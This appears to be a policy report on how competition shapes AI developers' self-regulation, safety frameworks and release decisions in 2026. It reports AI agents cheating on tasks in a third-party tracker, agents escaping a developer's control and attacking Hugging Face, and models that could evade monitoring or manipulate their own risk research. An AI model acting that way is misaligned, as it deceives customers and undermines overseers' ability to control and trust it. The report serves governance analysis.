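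The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000, but a different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other demands, which include court-ordered changes to its practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

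### How often models cheat

An outside test does not depend on what companies choose to disclose. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how AI models behave as agents. Across 25 scenarios, models cheated on their tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The table shows some of these results beside the companies' earlier scores.

| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
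|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 77% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Companies that score better on paper generally have models that cheat less, but Google is an exception. It has one safety framework and one grade, yet one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a company's score is a poor guide to any particular model. OpenAI's model had the lowest cheating rate, even though California was suing the company over agents that had escaped its control. Its agents' behaviour may have improved since July, or a low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios may have little to do with how agents behave in a company's own tests.

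Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, calls the tracker independent and reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. However, Gray Swan has a link to the industry through Zico Kolter, one of its founders, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, particularly as an OpenAI model did best, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

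Cheating mostly hurts the customer. If the rates carried over to ordinary work, a business that gave an agent 1,000 tasks would get about eight dishonest results from the best model and 628 from the worst. The difference would probably be smaller, because testers tend to choose situations where models are likely to cheat. Competition should discourage this kind of fault, but developers were selling models at both ends of the range. This may be because customers had no easy way to compare them before the tracker appeared, or because many customers will accept some cheating in return for a cheaper or faster model.

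The tracker should help distinguish these explanations. If buyers lacked only information, developers with high cheating rates should now lose customers or quickly improve their models. If neither happens, publishing more scores is unlikely to help much. Even a large fall in cheating would not show whether AI does less harm to people who never bought it. Measuring that would require a record of break-ins and other harms that doesn't depend on the developer noticing them. Hugging Face, for example, discovered the July attack independently of the developer.

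## How safety frameworks spread and were rewritten under competition

AI developers write their own safety rules and can change them. Since 2023 they have copied rules from one another, tightened some and loosened others. The dates and wording of those changes are useful evidence of how competition affects self-regulation.

### The argument for a race to the top

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. Fortune (2025) reported that he wants companies to compete to build safer systems, instead of rushing out products without minding the risks. His argument for this "race to the top" has three premises:

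1. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still succeed.
2. Its rivals then copy its safety practices.
3. The whole industry ends up with higher standards than it would otherwise have had.

Anthropic's growth supports the claim that a careful company can succeed. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2026 at about $81 billion, compared with roughly $70 billion for OpenAI. But rivals won't copy Anthropic's safety policy unless they think it helped the company succeed, and Ramp's sales records indicate that the success came mostly from Anthropic's coding tool.

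Amodei's argument depends more on recruits than on customers. He writes that customers and the media only "sometimes" have the same effect on rivals. The focus on recruits makes his argument more relevant to harms that markets ignore, because a researcher choosing an employer may care about people who will never buy the product.

Amodei also acknowledges that while a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, its lead accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. To check that, we would need to know how quickly and how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

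### Rivals, summits and staff

Anthropic published the first safety framework, and its main American competitors followed over the next two years.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Nearest government summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Bletchley Park, six weeks later |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley Park, six weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul, a few days later |
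| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, a week later |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (full) | 17 and 23 | Paris, the same week as the draft |

Anthropic credits its own example, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The phrase is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but understates the eight months Google DeepMind took.

The dates fit government pressure at least as well as rivalry. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced that autumn that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to have frameworks ready by the Paris summit. Meta and xAI published theirs as that deadline arrived. Three companies in a row thus published within about a week of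 a summit, which would be an odd coincidence if rivalry alone had driven the copying.

Governments could ask for frameworks partly because METR had proposed the idea and Anthropic had shown that a company would adopt it. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its slower rivals through governments rather than through market incentives. Government pressure increased the number of frameworks more than it improved their content. Gallagher describes xAI's first draft as largely placeholders.

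There is less evidence that staff drove the copying. Amodei's account of what recruits told rival companies gives no dates, so nobody can match it to the publication of a particular framework. Researchers could test the claim that staff drove the copying by asking people who turned down job offers in 2023 and 2024 what reasons they gave.

Anthropic also reports that some companies have introduced filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. If so, this is better evidence for a race to the top than another published document, because filters cost money to run and sometimes block honest customers. Anthropic doesn't name the companies or explain why they added the filters.

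### What Anthropic changed before 2026

Whether standards rise depends on what companies do with their frameworks after publishing them. Anthropic's early revisions tightened some requirements and loosened others. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from each danger level. But it also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

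In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include defences against the theft of model weights. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access and the skill to hide a theft. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Later that month Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But a company isn't under much constraint if it can change a standard in the month it has to meet it.

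### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ more as the danger increases. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

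| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones | Make a strong case that ordinary users and small teams can't do much more harm with the model |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make a strong case that even well-funded attackers can't reliably defeat the safeguards or steal the weights |
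| Replace or greatly accelerate top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish reports for outside review | Make a strong case that the model is safe from the most capable states and from the company's own insiders |

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe its models' dangers and protections and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. This is more information than most developers offer. Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a model capable of greatly accelerating research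 and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argues that governments have been slow to act and that no single company could provide some of the protections it might eventually need. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

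Testing was another difficulty. Anthropic had expected clear evidence of whether a model had crossed a threshold, but its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those tests could no longer prove that the models were safe, and they didn't prove that the models were dangerous either. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous skills, because any other conclusion could force a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

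Competition clearly influenced the decision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race on had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before it became too burdensome, because it expected that it would. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

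Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model. The other is when its precautions are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. It does not promise to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is when a race is most dangerous.

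A conditional promise can be sensible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies hold each other back because each limits its pace only as long as the other does. But in that model a company can quickly see what its rival is doing, whereas Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its condition also depends on all of its relevant competitors, so one careless company can release it from its promise.

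Anthropic updated the policy three more times in April and May 2026. In version 3.1 it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It always had that freedom, but rivals and the public can't rely on a voluntary pause as they could have relied on an obligatory one.

### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors' before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

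Google DeepMind had included a broader condition two months earlier, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework has a similar effect because it reserves the highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The same Meta model could therefore receive a lower rating if a rival had already released a comparable one. xAI's draft consisted mostly of placeholders, so it contained few commitments that could be weakened.

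Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework contained a similar warning that it might lower its safeguards if others did not match them. Such escape clauses evidently spread through the industry alongside the frameworks, though the order of publication doesn't prove that anyone copied the idea.

Each clause is reasonable when one company uses it but dangerous when every company does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer creates a 5% yearly chance of disaster, and that each other developer would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but if four did so, the risk would rise to 9%. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment helps, because rivals and regulators would at least see when safeguards begin to weaken. Its promise to stay more protective than the careless developer helps less, because that developer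 may have almost no safeguards.

### Less time for testing

A company under competitive pressure can keep its safety policy unchanged but spend less time carrying it out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) attributes the shorter tests to competition.

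OpenAI's reply is partly plausible, since software can now run in an afternoon many tests that once took people weeks. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for, and less with unexpected ones that a tester might find only after two months.

Google's case concerns which model it tested. On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said its further tests had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini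 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean the public used it for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of its predecessor.

Some tests would take longer than the time between releases even if companies hurried less. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that wanted such a result before each launch would have to release models much less often, and at present it would bear most of the commercial cost alone.

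### Models that companies held back

Developers have sometimes accepted that cost. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began anyway.

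An earlier case ended similarly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates published a replica that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. A developer can delay access to a model by withholding it, but the length of the delay depends on how soon others can replicate it.

In 2026 both leading developers slowed their work on new models as well as their releases. Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was doing so because of security and alignment concerns. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later wrote that in September the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist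 Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how much the pause set OpenAI back, because the claim comes from its own leaders and the company announced Astra the same month as the pause.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The delay to pretraining is at least six weeks. Anthropic takes in about $9 billion in six weeks at its November rate, but it will lose much less than that because its existing models will keep selling. A 5% loss of revenue over those six weeks,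 for example, would be about $470 million.

These measures slow research itself, so they count as restraint in Gan's model of the AI race, although in that model a small slowdown by one developer hardly affects the others. OpenAI proposed limits on the day Anthropic announced its delay, but OpenAI had already paused work by then, so the timing doesn't suggest that either company was simply copying the other.

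The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of withholding the model. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Users can often train away the refusals of a model that anyone can download, so removing knowledge is one of the few safeguards that a developer can leave in place, though a determined attacker could still train the missing material back in.

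These cases show that restraint is possible under competition. They don't show how common it is, because companies publicize the models they hold back and say little about those they considered holding back but released.

### Executives ask for a common limit

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). On September 9 OpenAI itself was calling for a slower race, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026). Two days later, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a report that Altman had told staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

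On September 12 Amodei adopted the letter's phrase for his own proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
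2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Amodei wanted government support for agreements between rivals to slow down, because such agreements can break competition law. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they also favoured a slower pace, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

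On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve human control while still building smarter AI. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of

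−log(the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next).

A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity expresses loss as the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing among. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, perplexity is *e*<sup>loss</sup>, so it fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

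In his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, yet Anthropic scores their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on his reply, reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

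Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because flawed training tasks appear to have contributed to recent incidents. In addition to loss, he proposed tracking how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

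Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on loss alone could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies might also respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the limit even less effective.

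The exchange did produce one clear case of a company copying a rival's openness. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Unlike the spread of safety frameworks, this happened without a summit. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the two sets of figures directly.

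### A common rule or an incumbents' bargain

Some critics think the leading developers want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the proposal "functions like a moat" against competitors. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

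The details of a proposed rule matter more than the motive for supporting it. Costly paperwork would burden small companies most, though Thomas argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry. A limit on capability would bind the leaders first and give everyone behind them time to catch up, so it would do little to protect them from competitors. It could still suit the leaders by ending an expensive contest among themselves. Musk's support doesn't fit either version of the theory neatly, since his company was behind and a slowdown would help it catch up.

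A company can also sincerely want a rule that benefits it. In the race models, every developer gains when a common rule replaces a race, so executives who believed what they said about the risks would propose much the same rule as executives who cared only about profit. The two groups would differ in what they did before a rule existed. OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's six-week delay and Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators all count in favour of sincerity, although the companies chose how large each sacrifice would be. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause, which is a reason not to rely on sincerity alone.

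Other critics think the proposals ask for too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, a deal among American companies would be too weak even if they all kept it.

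The Rupture Brief found no proposal for an outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays. Kaplan and Amodei do propose outside evaluators, who would work inside each company. Without such a check, a common limit would have the same weakness as a safety framework, because each developer would judge its own compliance.

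## Who decides whether a model is released

Each developer judges its own compliance with its safety framework, and in practice one or two executives usually make that judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta identify these executives in their published policies, but Google DeepMind and xAI don't.

### From the board to the chief executive

Legally, the decision starts with the board of directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors but can't order them to launch or withdraw a product.

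A large AI developer may release a model or a major update between any two board meetings, so directors leave releases to the chief executive and supervise the results. They can still make a release decision themselves or replace the chief executive. They have a duty to stay informed. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for having no proper system to monitor aircraft safety, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

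A safety framework gives other people a role in the release decision. Some may advise, some must be informed, and a few may block the release. The power to block matters far more than the other two, because a chief executive can release a model against advice.

### What five developers have written down

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind's document leaves the release decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". In a separate account of its AI governance, Google (2026) states that a Launch Review forum approves model releases.

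| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff, with outsiders for some deeper tests | Staff, with outsiders as needed | Staff, with outsiders where appropriate | Not specified |
| Who recommends | Staff experts, in a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified | Research, product and review teams | Not specified |
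| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Launch Review forum | Chief AI Officer or the risk director | Not specified |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve in one situation | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who must be told | Board, trust, staff and public | Public, for major releases; staff on request | Governments, about some unmitigated dangers | Public; authorities about internal use, as appropriate | Authorities, about incidents the law covers |
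| Is internal use covered? | Only if the risks are significantly greater than those already analysed | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, and some large-scale use | Only "high-risk" use, and not for misuse | Yes, through regular assessments | Yes, but with no separate procedure |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. The trustees and the board normally learn of a release decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. But the trustees and the board must approve the Risk Report if the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

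A veto is sensible here because competition makes that argument tempting. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, or what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The approval also applies to a report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, so it can release several models between reports.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses the group's chair and can act without the group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override it. The board's Safety and Security Committee, however, can halt a release under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, even if the model's test results would allow it. But the committee doesn't have to approve each release in advance, so directors must hear about a problem in time to use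 that power.

For European purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Those directors are unlikely to block a launch OpenAI wants, because a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors.

Meta's framework is inconsistent about who must approve a release. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk do so, while another requires the officer's approval. The director works for the officer, Alexandr Wang. Wang also leads the team that builds the models and "drives AI decisions at Meta", according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* (2026). He decides whether a model is safe enough to launch on time, and he would also have to explain a delay.

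*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that framework, calls its governance section "thin". xAI's governance section is even shorter. It says xAI will proceed only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable, but doesn't say who decides. If a release went wrong, outsiders couldn't tell from xAI's document whom to hold responsible.

Internal use is the most obvious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, and relies on background checks and access restrictions for its own staff. Anthropic gives itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only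 "in some cases". The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to assess these risks before staff use a model widely.

### Votes, contracts and computing power

These documents name office holders, but other people may have more influence over whether a model is released. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. These founders have enough votes to replace the board, which can overrule the company's managers.

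Founder control can protect a careful company as well as a careless one. Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year, and other shareholders could not remove him. The effect of market pressure therefore depends more on the founder's judgment at Meta than at a company whose investors can dismiss its chief executive. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei lack this protection because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and Anthropic's trust can elect most of its board.

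Investors rarely vote on products, but they can attach conditions to their money. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment in OpenAI if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. That condition didn't concern a particular model, but an investor could also set a revenue target that the company can meet only by launching a product. Outsiders seldom see such contracts. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. This review is useful because a delivery date is easier to change before the company has promised it to a customer.

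Suppliers of computing power influence the timing too. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $12 billion a year for data centres and intends to use a quarter of that capacity to serve a new model. Each month of delay leaves $250 million of capacity without its intended use. The developer must still pay for this capacity, but can reduce the loss by using some of it for research or older models. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Google also competes with it. A supplier in this position could affect a launch by offering or withholding extra capacity, even without a formal say in the decision.

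Whoever controls the test results also has power over the people who formally decide, because directors can't object to a danger that management has left out of its summary. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving its board the same Risk Report that the executives approved, along with internal criticism of it. At least 200 employees also see the report without redactions, so management would find it hard to give the directors a more favorable version.

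That protection depends on sound evidence. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and could manipulate it. The executives would then be judging a model partly on evidence that the model, or one like it, had produced.

### One release, from test to sign-off

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure, so it is the easiest to illustrate with an example. Suppose the company has told customers that a new coding model will arrive on June 30. The dates and results in this example are invented.

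1. **June 8.** Staff confirm that the framework covers the model. The Safety Advisory Group settles any doubt.
2. **June 9 to 14.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best available tools. It passes the score that signals a possible "High" capability in cybersecurity. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. **June 16.** The advisory group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study. The launch date already matters, because a two-week study would end on June 30 and leave no time to act on the results. The group decides to treat the model as High without waiting for more evidence.
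4. **June 17 to 25.** Staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. On June 24 testers find a way around a filter. Fixing and retesting it will take ten days.
5. **June 26.** The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different conditions. The framework tells it to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It recommends letting a few vetted security firms use the model on June 30 and everyone else after the fix.
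6. **June 27.** The chief executive makes the final decision. He can accept the recommendation, delay the whole launch, or accept the remaining risk and release the model to everyone. Sales forecasts and a rival's launch date can now enter the decision directly.
7. **June 27 to 30.** The board's committee can reverse him, if someone tells its members about the disagreement.
8. **June 30.** OpenAI publishes its test results and the reasons for its decision, then monitors how people use the model.

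The deadline doesn't always discourage caution. In the third step, assuming the worst was quicker than finding out, at least for a company that already had most of the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. The pressure to release is greater in the fifth and sixth steps, when the company has announced the date and the flawed filter is the only remaining obstacle.

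Blame for a delay is also easier to assign than blame for a bad release. If the launch slips by ten days, everyone in the company will know that the advisory group asked for the time, and leadership decides whether the group's members keep their seats. If criminals exploit the flaw before OpenAI fixes it, the testers, the advisers, the chief executive and the attacker can all share the blame. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2%. An adviser who always approves such releases will look right 98 times out of 100, and one who always objects will look like an obstacle just as often.

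OpenAI has some protections against this. It records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation. The framework provides for a fast-track review when a danger develops quickly, but not when a product is late. Agreeing on the time for testing before marketing staff choose a launch date would also help.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), part of its response to the Hugging Face attack, describes new monitoring for training and testing. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous to pause it. A similar rule for releases would require whoever wants to launch a model to show that a known flaw doesn't matter.

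The same episode shows how much discretion OpenAI's leaders still have. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have done so in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it still planned to update the framework but had not done so. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when a possibly Critical model counts as Critical, which the company's leaders also decide.

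### Separating builders, checkers and auditors

Banks often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. The people who make loans are responsible for the risks they take. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the lenders' decisions. Internal auditors, who work for the bank but report to the board, check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs.

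Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023) that AI developers adopt the same structure. Researchers and product teams would form the first line and risk specialists the second. He made a fuller case for the third line, internal auditors, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*.

An internal auditor would not approve individual releases. In the invented example, the auditor might compare the Capabilities Report with the original test logs, or count the studies the company had cut short in the past year to meet a launch date. This would give directors a source of information that the chief executive didn't control. Employees could also take complaints to the auditor. Schuett accepts that audits slow a company down, that managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that auditors need enough skill to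 recognise a bad practice.

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence in banks had become blurred and that the staff who earned the revenue dominated those meant to check them. Whether such a structure works therefore depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checkers.

Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model, but its risk director depends on the Chief AI Officer for staff, money and computing power. A separate governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management, which might compensate for this dependence if the team can report to the board without going through him. OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's advisers. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer.

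Anthropic has several parts of an audit function. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were safe. Companies that signed the White House accord must also set up board committees.

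Some critics want the people who check a model before release to have a veto. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants one for OpenAI's advisory group. A veto would make commercial pressure easier to resist, but leadership could respond by appointing more agreeable advisers, so it would work better if the board appointed them. A more modest reform would let the chief executive override the group only after sending written reasons to the board. There would then be a record of who overrode the group and when, and directors would have a chance to stop the override before the launch.

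### Washington joins the decision

The US government used to take part in releases only when developers invited it. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Under this arrangement, they could warn a company about a model but could not stop its release.

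In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine such models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Just Security, a legal forum, notes that the order expressly creates no licensing system, and argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

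The Commerce Department, however, already had authority over exports. On June 12 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can also cut off Americans, because a company that sells online often can't tell which users are foreign.

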